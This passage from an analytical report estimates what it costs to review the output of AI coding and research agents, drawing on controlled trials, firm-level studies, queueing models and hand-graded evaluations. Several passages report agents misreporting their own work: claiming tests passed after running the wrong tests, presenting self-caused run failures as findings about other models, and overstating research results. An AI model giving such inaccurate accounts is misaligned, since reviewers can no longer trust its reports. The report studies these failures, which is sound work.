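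These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code, but even a rough repair cost changes the result a lot. If repairing a failed patch for the $400 task costs the same proportion of the price of doing it by hand, about $215, the expected cost at an acceptance rate of 20% falls from $415 to $267. Even if the reviewer never accepted a patch unchanged, using the agent would cost less than doing the task by hand, since tokens, review and repair together come to $310. To know whether an agent saves them time, developers need to track how long they spend fixing its work as well as how often they accept it.

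The rule leaves out the cost of faults that the reviewer misses. Lijo proposes a break-even defect cost, which is the saving per task divided by the increase in the share of tasks that end up with an undetected fault. At an acceptance rate of 50%, the $400 task saves $105. If finished work made with the agent contains a serious fault five percentage points more often than hand-written work, using the agent saves money only if such a fault costs less than $2,100 to fix. A serious fault may cost less than that in an internal dashboard but far more in a payment system.

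### How long developers take with AI

The best-known experiment on AI and coding time is now mainly of historical interest, because its developers used the AI tools available from February to June 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 developers to complete 246 real issues in projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each issue whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%, but issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

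METR's staff also labeled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the pieces of code it generated, and most reported making major changes to AI code. If review and cleanup had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the slowdown would still have been about 8%. Checking was therefore a substantial part of the slowdown, but prompting, waiting and failed attempts also contributed.

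The trial's times exclude the time a colleague spent reviewing the finished pull request, but include the time its author spent responding to the review. Lijo's reanalysis found that responding took 14.9 minutes per issue with AI allowed and 9.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Lijo also calculated that the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues, because each developer did each issue only once.

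A second trial, which began in August 2025, gave more favorable but less reliable results. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

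METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One reported avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran had trouble saying how long a task took. METR is now changing the study's design.

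As a cheaper alternative, METR estimated time savings from its staff's 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026. A model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. These estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time staff spent at the tool, depending on the person. The person with the largest savings ran more than two main agents at once on average. METR checked the model's estimates against only 34 human estimates, and the two were typically within a factor of two or three of each other.

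The method probably misses a lot of review because it counts a ten-minute window as working time only if the person typed a message to Claude Code in it. If someone reads a long change for half an hour without typing a message, that time isn't counted, and neither is the time a colleague spends reviewing the pull request elsewhere. METR treats its results as a soft upper bound for other reasons, including that people use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. In one staff member's sample of eight pull requests, about three and a half were work of this kind.

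For such work, the break-even rule should use the value of the result instead of *H*. If a developer would never have spent $400 on a dashboard that is worth $150 to the team, a failed attempt means going without the dashboard. The agent then has to succeed at least 63% of the time to cover its cost of $95 per attempt. Workers' own estimates also differ between speed and value. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median reported speedup was three times, while the median estimates of how much more value they produced ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

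Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, applied a similar method to the public repository for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Three models estimated how long each of 7,524 merged pull requests would have taken one engineer without AI, and Epoch AI added up the estimates for each working day of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of those days contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure is based on only two days out of 101, and the share was around 1% in the second half of 2025, so most of the growth came in 2026. The estimates are also uncertain, since the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest for the median pull request.

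Epoch AI's figures concern the value of *H* and don't include review times, but they give an idea of how much work reviewers might face. If reading a change took 27% as long as writing it by hand, as in GDPval, a day's output that would take 24 hours to write by hand would take a colleague about six and a half hours to review.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Automated tests are the cheapest check on an agent's code, and many benchmarks count a task as solved if the tests pass, but reviewers are stricter. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to judge 296 AI-generated patches for three established open-source projects. The patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues, and came from five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches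 were from AI.

The maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, because the patches had poor code quality, broke other parts of the project, or failed to fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only half of those that take about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

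Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human developers normally can. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do, and the gap may be smaller for newer models.

The gap matters when *p* comes from a benchmark. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks and a reviewer would merge half of those patches. With 60% as the acceptance rate, using the agent on the $400 task appears to save $145, but at the true rate of 30% it saves only $25. The tests are still useful as a filter. If the developer reviews only the patches that pass, the average review cost falls from $75 to $45, and the saving rises to $55.

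An agent's report that tests passed is weaker evidence, because the agent may have run the wrong tests. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, that had passed a test the agent chose. In about half of them, the agent had run the file or module containing the benchmark's hidden tests, and 28% of those patches still failed them. When the agent had run other tests from the project or only a script of its own, 40% failed the hidden tests.

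Faults can also get past the maintainers. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 fixes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Nine brought no significant speedup or made the software slower. Nearly half changed the software's behavior on inputs that their tests never reached. When a fix came with tests, those tests usually also passed on the old, slow code.

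Agents' acceptance rates have improved in everyday use. Jellyfish had found a gap in merge rates between agent-made and unassisted pull requests, but it closed in the spring of 2026. If the agents' rate rose from 60% to 80%, an increase about the size of the gap Tessl reported, the expected cost of the $400 task would fall from $255 to $175.

Jellyfish attributes the change to better models and to users learning to work with them. The falling share of requests that got any human review at He and colleagues' company suggests that reviewers may also have become less strict. Merge rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. In popular open-source projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-made pull requests, although a maintainer can read a request without leaving a comment. A quick merge also doesn't prove that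 a change was easy to check. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' requests were merged faster than human ones and drew more comments, but the differences were negligible.

### When checking is cheap

How long to spend on a review is partly a choice, and Lijo has a simple model of it. The reviewer searches for a fault that may or may not be there. If there is one, it takes *m* minutes to find on average, and the chance of having missed it shrinks exponentially as the search goes on. Let *d* be the probability that the work has a fault, *c* the cost in minutes of missing it, and *f* the time needed to fix it if the reviewer finds it. The review time that minimizes the total expected cost is:

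best review time = *m* × ln(*d*/*d*₀), where *d*₀ = *m*/(*c* − *f*)

Checking isn't worth the time if the probability of a fault is below a threshold, *d*₀. In Lijo's example, a fault takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to fix, but wastes ten hours if the reviewer misses it, so *d*₀ is about 0.85%. The reviewer should spend 18 minutes checking work that has a 30% chance of being faulty, 12 minutes if the chance is 10%, and less than a minute if it is 1%.

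Making faults easier to find shortens the review and leaves fewer faults undetected. Suppose an agent's work has a 10% chance of a fault. If the code is obscure and finding a fault takes 20 minutes instead of 5, the best review time rises from 12 minutes to 22, and the share of work with an undetected fault rises from 0.85% to 3.4%. A better model would also shorten the review, but that share would stay at 3.4% until the model was reliable enough that nobody needed to check its work. To show with 95% confidence that a model's fault rate is below the 0.85% threshold, someone would have to check about 350 pieces of its work and find no faults.

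The model assumes that each piece of work has at most one fault that matters and that the reviewer knows how often faults occur. Neither assumption is quite realistic, but the importance of *m* in the model fits what makes code easy to review in practice.

Good tests lower the cost of checking code the most. If a developer needs a function that converts dates between formats and already has 200 correct examples, a computer can test the agent's version against them in a second. The developer then only has to review how the code is written and consider dates that the examples leave out.

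Small changes are also easier to check, because a reviewer can follow every line and see what it affects. The human-written fixes in METR's sample of SWE-bench tasks changed about 17 lines on average. In *Merged, Not Measured*, maintainers were more likely to accept smaller fixes that removed code than large additions, though it is unclear whether making a given fix smaller would have improved its chances.

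Some results are also easy to check by eye. Anyone can see in a few seconds whether a button is in the right place or a chart has the right labels, even if writing the code would have taken an hour. This check is little help in judging whether the code will be easy to maintain, but that may not matter for a prototype.

### When checking costs nearly as much as writing

Reviewing unfamiliar code can take almost as long as writing it. The reviewer has to learn how the surrounding code works before judging a change, and learning that is much of the work of writing the change.

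An agent can save less time for developers who know the code well. The developers in METR's first trial had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI slowed them down more on the issues they knew best. Even if tokens are free, an expert who could make a change in 30 minutes and needs 15 to review the agent's version must accept at least half of the attempts to break even. A newcomer who would need four hours to make the change and one hour to review it has to accept only a quarter, but is also more likely to accept a bad change.

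Requirements that nobody wrote down cause similar trouble. All four of the test-passing patches in METR's 2025 study lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Haider and Zimmermann's analysis of 19,450 review comments on agents' pull requests, in which reviewers often raised documentation, code style, testing and security as well as whether the code worked. A reviewer can see that a comment is badly written, but the change contains no sign of a rule that the agent was never given. Writing the rules down for the agent moves some of this effort to the start of the task. Agents seem to need the detail. GPT-5's results got worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut their task descriptions to 42% of their original length.

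Security is probably the hardest case. A developer adding input validation to a login function needs one set of rules that works, but the reviewer has to consider every input an attacker might try, because a single one that gets through can be enough for a break-in. Ordinary tests cover only the inputs that someone thought of, so they can't show that the code is secure. Bhati also reports that agent-written code in the SWE-chat dataset had more security vulnerabilities than human-written code, which gives reviewers more to find. If a thorough security review of the $400 task costs $300 instead of $75, the agent has to succeed 80% of the time to break even.

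## What happens to review in firms that adopt coding agents?

The break-even rule applies to one task at a time and assumes that a reviewer is free to check it. In a firm, an agent's pull request joins a queue with everyone else's, and a change that takes an hour to check may wait two days until someone has that hour. The most detailed evidence on this is in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a working paper by two Harvard economists that uses Jellyfish's customer data. Some of its results have changed in revisions since the first version, which was finished in January 2026.

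### Comparing firms that adopted at different times

The August version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Jellyfish's software collects these events from code repositories, calendars, personnel records, AI tool usage logs, and task trackers such as Jira. In Jira, a team records each piece of work as an issue and resolves it once the code is running in the product. Chen and Stratton can therefore see both how much code a firm's engineers wrote and how much work they finished.

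To estimate what agents changed, the researchers use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time at firms that adopted an agent with the change at firms that had not. Suppose firm A buys a coding agent in June and its monthly pull requests rise from 100 to 140, while firm B, which has no agent, sees a rise from 100 to 110 over the same period. The method subtracts B's increase of 10 from A's increase of 40 and attributes the remaining 30 requests to the agent. If B buys an agent in December, it is then compared with firms that still have none. Because firms adopt agents at different times, the estimate does not depend on what else happened in one particular month.

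The subtraction is only right if A would have gained 10 requests without the agent, as B did, and nobody can observe that. Chen and Stratton defend the assumption by pointing to how companies buy software. A firm has to gather information, get approval from its security and legal staff and usually run a small trial. These steps take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons plausibly unrelated to how fast the firm is growing.

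That defense is reasonable but incomplete. If a new head of engineering brings in agents and stricter review rules in the same quarter, the method will attribute the slower reviews to the agents.

A firm also counts as an adopter even if most of its engineers ignore the tool, which lowers the estimates. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used the same design on open-source projects and dated adoption from a project's first agent-made pull request. This ensures that somebody used the agent, but people may be more likely to try one when they are about to be busy anyway.

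### More code, and somewhat more finished work

In the August version, AI assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types or answer questions in a chat window, made little difference. Agents led firms' engineers to write 30% more lines of code, make 20% more commits and open 23% more pull requests. Yet the firms did not resolve significantly more issues, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. The issues didn't seem to be getting bigger either. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average prediction didn't change after firms adopted agents.

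Jellyfish had announced a preliminary version of the study, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, under the heading "productivity paradox". Besides slow review, it suggested that engineers might spend the saved time on testing or old problems in the code, and that cautious companies might use AI on minor bugs. It also said that pull requests were moving through its customers' pipelines faster. By August, Chen and Stratton were reporting longer reviews, more comments and a larger share of changes that needed revision.

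Chen and Stratton revised the paper again on November 14. Woodruff (2026) summarizes the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| | August version | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Engineers and other workers | about 700,000 | 720,542 |
| End of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
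| Resolved issues | no significant rise | +13.7% (borderline significant) |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the upper bound in the August version. Both estimates could be right, because the revision adds five months in which agents improved and more engineers presumably used them. But at least 63 firms also left the sample, while the number of people in it rose, so part of the increase may come from Chen and Stratton counting a different set of firms.

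Finished work probably rises when firms adopt agents, but by much less than the amount of code. In the November figures, firms have about 19% more pull requests to review for every issue they resolve. The bleakest summary of the August version, that agents produce more code but no more software, no longer fits the evidence well.

### Hours move from coding to review

After a firm adopts agents, the time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved rises by 56.1%, according to Woodruff's summary of the revision. Requests wait 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and approval takes 58.5% longer once review begins. The total could not grow by less than both of its parts if all three figures described the same requests, so Chen and Stratton presumably estimated them separately. Comments per change rise by 38.6%.

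Chen and Stratton also estimate that labor spent on coding falls by 22.7% and labor spent on review rises by 43.4%. Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week and spends about five of them on review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on governing AI-assisted development, puts writing and testing code at 25–35% of all development work, which would be about 12 hours. This developer would spend 2.7 fewer hours a week coding and 2.2 more reviewing. On these rough numbers, the extra review offsets about four fifths of the coding time that agents save.

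If review labor rises by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, labor per request rises by only about 6%, far below the 50% assumed in the earlier estimate from Jellyfish's data. This suggests that the 58.5% is mostly elapsed time, when the request is with its author for repairs or waiting for the reviewer to return to it. But the 6% is an average over all requests. If people now approve more requests without reading them, the ones they do read may take much longer to review than before.

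Firms can't easily shorten the delays by hiring. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. Woodruff compares this with 17.2% for a reviewer picked at random, but the two figures add up to exactly 100%, so the smaller one may be the share of reviews by people who were new to the code. Even without a good comparison, 82.8% is high. New employees need time to learn the code, and until they do, the pace of review is limited by the few people who understand it. Chen and Stratton's forecasts for the next five years depend heavily on whether review gets faster.

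The study found no significant change in bug reports per developer after adoption, and the estimate was slightly negative. Two days before writing about the revision, Woodruff had published an essay saying that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without much thought. Woodruff withdrew that claim and now thinks reviewers at these firms are catching the faults and sending the work back, which is why so little of the extra code turns into extra software.

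Bug reports in Jira may undercount faults, because they depend on someone noticing a fault and reporting it, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The paper has no data on outages, as Woodruff points out, and companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. At He and colleagues' company, more requests went through with no human review. Still, if agents had made the software at these 655 firms much buggier, engineers would probably have filed more bug reports by August 2026.

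### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a much steeper fall from code to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers with public projects on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, and used Microsoft's internal records to see when many of them started using its AI tools. Demirer also worked on the model of AI chains.

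They sorted the tools into three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that take a task away and return with a pull request. Together, the three generations raised output by these factors:

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests opened | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
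| Releases | 1.3× |

The last row leaves out the third generation, because, as Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains, those agents cannot release software themselves.

Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers who appear not to use AI in the same year may be using it undetected. As a check, they ran the same comparison for people who adopted non-AI tools and found very small effects.

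The 2.8-fold rise in commits is much larger than Chen and Stratton's 20%, but the two studies average over different things. Chen and Stratton include every engineer at an adopting firm, whether or not they use an agent. Demirer and colleagues include only people who adopted the tools, and they average each person's percentage change, so a rise from one commit a week to three counts as much as a rise from 50 to 150. Before adopting agents, the median developer in their samples made only two or three commits a week, and the less active developers gained the most.

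Their explanation for the decline is that each stage needs the output of the stage before it and also human effort, and that one is a poor replacement for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, a stage needs the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs cars and drivers. Above one, enough code could make up for a shortage of reviewers. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25. If the output of one stage grows by a factor *A* while human effort at the next stage stays the same, then with this elasticity the next stage's output grows by:

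(*θ* × *A*⁻³ + 1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)

Here *θ* is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when its input rises by 1%, starting from the level before AI. If *θ* is one half, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount.

Human effort changes in practice. Demirer and colleagues call the assumption that it stays the same a significant simplification, and the firms Chen and Stratton studied moved labor into review.

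The table is not a good measure of the review bottleneck, because most of the decline comes before a colleague reviews the code. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the fall from 17.3 to 1.3 happens before anyone opens a pull request. Some of that may come from developers checking the agent's work and throwing it away, and some may come from agents writing long-winded code. The next step, from pull requests to projects, is hard to interpret, since a developer can get many more requests approved without touching any more projects.

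Some of the limits also come after review. The number of new apps on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store has risen sharply since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise on any of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. Faster review would not change that. Chen and Stratton's paper is much better evidence about review because they measured it directly.

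### Why a few more requests can mean a much longer wait

Suppose a reviewer can handle 10 pull requests a day. One might expect no delays until the tenth request, but requests arrive unevenly and some take much longer to review than others. If both vary at random, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time between submitting a request and getting it back:

average delay = 1 ÷ (requests the reviewer can handle per day − requests that arrive per day)

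With 7 review requests arriving per day, the average delay is a third of a day. With 9 it is a full day, so 29% more requests triple the delay. At 9.5 it is two days, and at 10 or more the queue grows without limit.

A review queue shrinks only when the reviewer has time to spare. A reviewer who can handle 10 requests a day is free 30% of the time if 7 arrive each day, and can clear the backlog from a busy morning by the afternoon. If 9 arrive each day, the reviewer is free only 10% of the time, and the same backlog may last for days.

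*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* explains the review bottleneck with Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, a management theory which holds that speeding up any step except the slowest one does not increase total output. According to queueing theory, waits grow even before review becomes the slowest step. The reviewer in this example could handle all 9 requests a day, but developers would still wait three times as long as before.

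### Why delays grew less than that

If the firms in Chen and Stratton's November revision had started at 7 requests a day, a 35.7% increase would have brought them to 9.5 a day and made the delay six times as long, from a third of a day to two days. The actual delay grew to only about 1.6 times its earlier length.

Reviewers may not have been very busy to begin with. A reviewer who can handle 10 requests a day and receives 5 has an average delay of a fifth of a day. With 35.7% more requests, the delay grows by about 56%, almost exactly the observed figure. The predicted growth depends heavily on how busy reviewers were at the start, but the match doesn't show that they were half idle, because other things changed too.

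Firms also devoted more labor to review, and a small increase in capacity can greatly shorten delays when a queue is crowded. If our reviewer can handle 11.4 requests a day instead of 10, the delay at 9.5 arrivals a day is about half a day instead of two days. That 14% increase in capacity is enough to reduce a sixfold rise in delay to the observed 56%. Measured review labor rose by three times that 14%, but this measure counts hours used, which increase when reviewers are busier even if they have no more hours available.

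Sharing a queue also helps. If two such reviewers take requests from one list that receives 18 a day, the average delay is about half a day, compared with a full day if each has a separate list of 9. This only works if both know the code, and the 82.8% figure suggests that sharing has limits. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) describes a junior engineer, interviewed for the study, on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes and looked at the junior's work about once a week. A 56% average can easily include many teams with no problem and a few like this one.

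When the queue is long, people also ask a colleague to look at an urgent change first, or hold back their next request until the last one has gone through. The growing share of unreviewed requests at He and colleagues' company suggests that some stop asking for review at all. Part of the delay also doesn't depend on how busy the reviewer is, which makes the percentage increase in the total delay smaller. For example, a request submitted on Friday evening will probably wait until Monday whether 7 or 9 others arrived that day.

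AI reviewers are a less convincing explanation. Woodruff reports that 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but that people still did most of the reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at one large software company and found that those who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. This gives little reason to think the tools help, though the comparison may have hidden a real benefit if the teams with the worst backlogs were the most eager to try them.

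### Too many requests, or worse ones?

Pipeline Mag, whose articles are AI-generated, argues from the August version that reviewers' main problem is poor drafts. Changes requested per pull request nearly doubled after firms adopted agents, while the size of requests stayed flat. If poor drafts are the main problem, adding reviewers won't fix it.

Higher volume alone doesn't easily explain the November figures. If agents sent more requests of the same quality, each would wait longer for a reviewer to start, but the review itself would go as before. A hurried reviewer might even write fewer comments. Instead, the time after the start of review grew about as much as the wait before it, and comments per change rose too. In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI changes both how much code engineers write and how good it is when it reaches the reviewer.

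Longer reviews and more comments could have causes other than worse drafts. Reviewers with long queues take longer both to start a review and to return to it after the author has made fixes, so a higher volume of requests can slow both stages. Reviewers may also have become stricter. Another engineer told Chen and Stratton about outages caused by AI-generated commits, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. A rule like that would slow reviews even if all later commits were flawless. AI review tools may account for some of the additional comments.

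A better test is to compare AI-made and human-made requests in the same company, where both compete for the same people's attention. In the company He and colleagues studied, AI-made requests took about 20% longer after the first human review, after adjusting for size. If worse drafts explained all of the 58.5% increase in the firms Chen and Stratton studied, one would expect a gap at least that large, and larger still if people wrote some of the requests. The 20% figure comes from a single company, and its developers may have given agents the easier tasks, which would hide some of the difference. It is still the closest thing to a direct measurement, and it suggests that worse drafts account for some of the slowdown, but probably less than half.

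The two causes are also hard to separate because poor drafts increase the volume of reviews. The reviewer in the earlier example can handle 10 requests a day and receives 7 new ones. If 10% of reviews end with the request going back to its author and later rejoining the queue, the reviewer has to do 7.8 reviews a day. A request then spends an average of half a day in the queue and under review, counting all its visits but not the author's repairs. If 20% go back, the reviewer has to do 8.75 reviews a day and the average doubles to a full day, even though developers submit no more new requests than before.

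In the survey and in 24 interviews, Murphy-Hill found that writing code with AI increased the burden on reviewers through the number and size of pull requests and through a lack of "author stewardship", with authors not taking enough responsibility for what they submitted. An author who has barely read the agent's code cannot answer a question about it, so the reviewer has to work out the answer or wait while the author does. The developers thought companies could help most by giving review more support and resources, moving some of the checking back to authors, and saving reviewers' attention for the most important questions.

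Woodruff also wants to start with authors, who should generate less code, keep changes small and read the agent's work before passing it on. In the example, if authors caught enough faults to bring the share of returned requests from 20% back to 10%, the delay would fall from a day to half a day. To get the same result by adding reviewers, the firm would need 12.5% more review capacity, and the added reviewers would have to know the code already.

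## What does it cost to check the work of research agents?

Before relying on an agent's research report, a reader may have to repeat much of the work the agent was supposed to save. A software team that receives an agent's pull request usually has tests to run and a colleague who knows the code, but the reader of a research report often has neither.

### Why a report is harder to check than code

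Errors in code often show up when the program runs. One that mishandles dates, for example, will eventually crash or print a wrong date. A wrong percentage in a report is harder to notice because the report reads the same either way.

A research agent's report may cite a source that doesn't support its claim, or the agent may have mishandled the data. If an agent drops every survey response with a missing income, for example, it may remove most of the poorest households, and the final chart will look just as tidy. Omissions are even harder to find, because the report doesn't mention the studies the agent failed to read.

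Tracing a number to its source doesn't always reveal that it was misinterpreted. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. The agent then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader could have confirmed the 22% in the logs, but to discover the mistake they would have had to ask why the runs had failed.

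The most thorough check is to repeat the research or compare it with existing research. Owen and Bye (2026) did the latter in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asking agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of that paper's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". They could measure the shortfall because people had already answered the question, but a company that gives an agent a new question has no such answer to compare with the agent's.

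Computers can at least redo the calculations. For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the data and code behind 4,452 articles from five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.) These were published papers, mostly from before agents, so it would be unfair to expect agents' reports to be free of discrepancies. But a discrepancy can be a rounding difference or a serious error, and someone has to decide which. At half an hour per article, reviewing the flagged articles would take 1,730 hours.

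### Checking one cited claim

Suppose an agent writes a road safety report for a city council. In one sentence, the agent claims that protected cycle lanes reduce injuries by 40% and cites a journal article.

The reader first opens the article to confirm that it exists and is the one the agent named, which takes perhaps a minute. Finding the 40% figure takes perhaps another two minutes, or longer if the article gives only injury counts and the reader has to calculate the percentage.

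Then the reader compares the sentence with the finding, which might take three minutes. The article may report 40% fewer injuries *per kilometer cycled*, in which case the agent copied the number correctly but got the claim wrong. If the new lanes led many more people to cycle, the total number of injuries could have fallen by much less, or risen.

The article may also repeat a figure from an earlier study, which takes another five minutes to find and check. Finally, the reader has to judge whether the evidence is any good. For example, they need to check whether the city put the lanes on streets that had just had an unusually bad year, and whether later studies have found a smaller effect. Ten minutes is a low estimate for this step.

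| How far the reader goes | Minutes per citation | Hours for 60 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the source exists | 1 | 1 |
| Find the number in it | 3 | 3 |
| Compare the claim with the finding | 6 | 6 |
| Trace the finding to the original study | 11 | 11 |
| Judge the quality of the evidence | 21 | 21 |

These times are assumptions for a reader who knows the subject and has access to paywalled sources. Few readers would spend the same time on all 60 citations. If 40 need three minutes each, 15 need ten, and the five that the recommendation depends on need 30 each, checking them takes seven hours. The experts in OpenAI's GDPval study took slightly less than that on average to produce a piece of work from scratch, and under two hours to review one. If a person would need 20 hours to write the report, then by the break-even rule the agent has to produce an acceptable one at least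 35% of the time, even if its tokens are free.

A person who writes the report by hand also spends hours on the sources, but those hours count as research. The reader of an agent's report starts without having read any of them.

### Checking less than everything

A reader with one hour can check ten citations at six minutes each. If six of a report's 60 citations are faulty and the reader picks at random, the chance of finding at least one is 68%. Checking 20 citations in two hours raises that chance to 92%. If only one citation is faulty, the reader has a one in six chance of finding it in an hour. Random checks are therefore a quick way to find out whether a report was written carelessly, but a poor way to find out whether its main claim is right. It is better to start with the claims that the conclusion depends on.

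Neither approach finds missing studies, but the reader can estimate how many there are by doing a short search. Suppose the reader finds 12 relevant articles and the agent cited nine of them. The agent then probably found about three quarters of the relevant literature. If all 60 of its sources are relevant, about 20 others are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate of missing articles will be too low if the reader and the agent used the same search engine, because both will have missed the same articles.

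Better models may make the quick checks less useful. After early access to Anthropic's model, Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations (made-up facts or sources) and are therefore harder to describe. This is one experienced user's impression, but if it holds generally, confirming that sources exist will rarely catch anything, and a larger share of the remaining faults will take 20 minutes to find.

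Agents can shorten the search by recording where their numbers came from. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies and a ledger showing which output file each of 1.92 million figures came from. That is about 2,050 figures per study, which would take a person 34 hours to trace at a minute each. Most of the experiments used fairly small open models, so anyone could check the results by running the code. Still, a ledger like this would not have flagged GPT-6 Astra's 22%. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) also reports that the agents' research was rigorous but still needed human guidance.

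Access to the files also matters for reviewers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an AI reviewer's verdict on agent-written papers cannot be trusted by itself. Peer reviewers who considered the underlying artifacts found three kinds of failure.

### Grading research work by hand

Epoch AI has tested how much of its own work models can do, and its staff graded the results by hand. For each task, they used a rubric listing what they would expect from an employee and counted how many of the items the model's work met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The first round, in October 2026, gave six models 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

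*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of a second round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. A manager who used the index to decide how closely to check each model's work would have checked both equally closely.

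In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. Checking citations would catch none of these problems. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking an agent to assess its own work would do little to reduce the checking needed.

A model that scores 82% still leaves people with more than 18% of the work. In October, the best models scored 65%. Hong and colleagues wrote that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it, and that a person still has to find and fix each mistake. On a task with 20 equally weighted requirements, a model that scores 65% fails seven and one that scores 82% fails three or four. The reviewer has about half as many failures to fix with the better model, but has to check all 20 requirements in both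 cases.

Hand grading also takes the evaluator a lot of time. Six models doing 11 tasks produce 66 pieces of work, which would take about 120 hours to grade at GDPval's average review time. This limits how many tasks a small organization can include, and 11 tasks from a single employer are a narrow sample. Some of the standards, such as chart style, were also specific to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI dropped one task from the evaluation, basic chart generation, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. A basic chart is also one of the few research products a person can check at a glance.

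### More hypotheses than anyone can test

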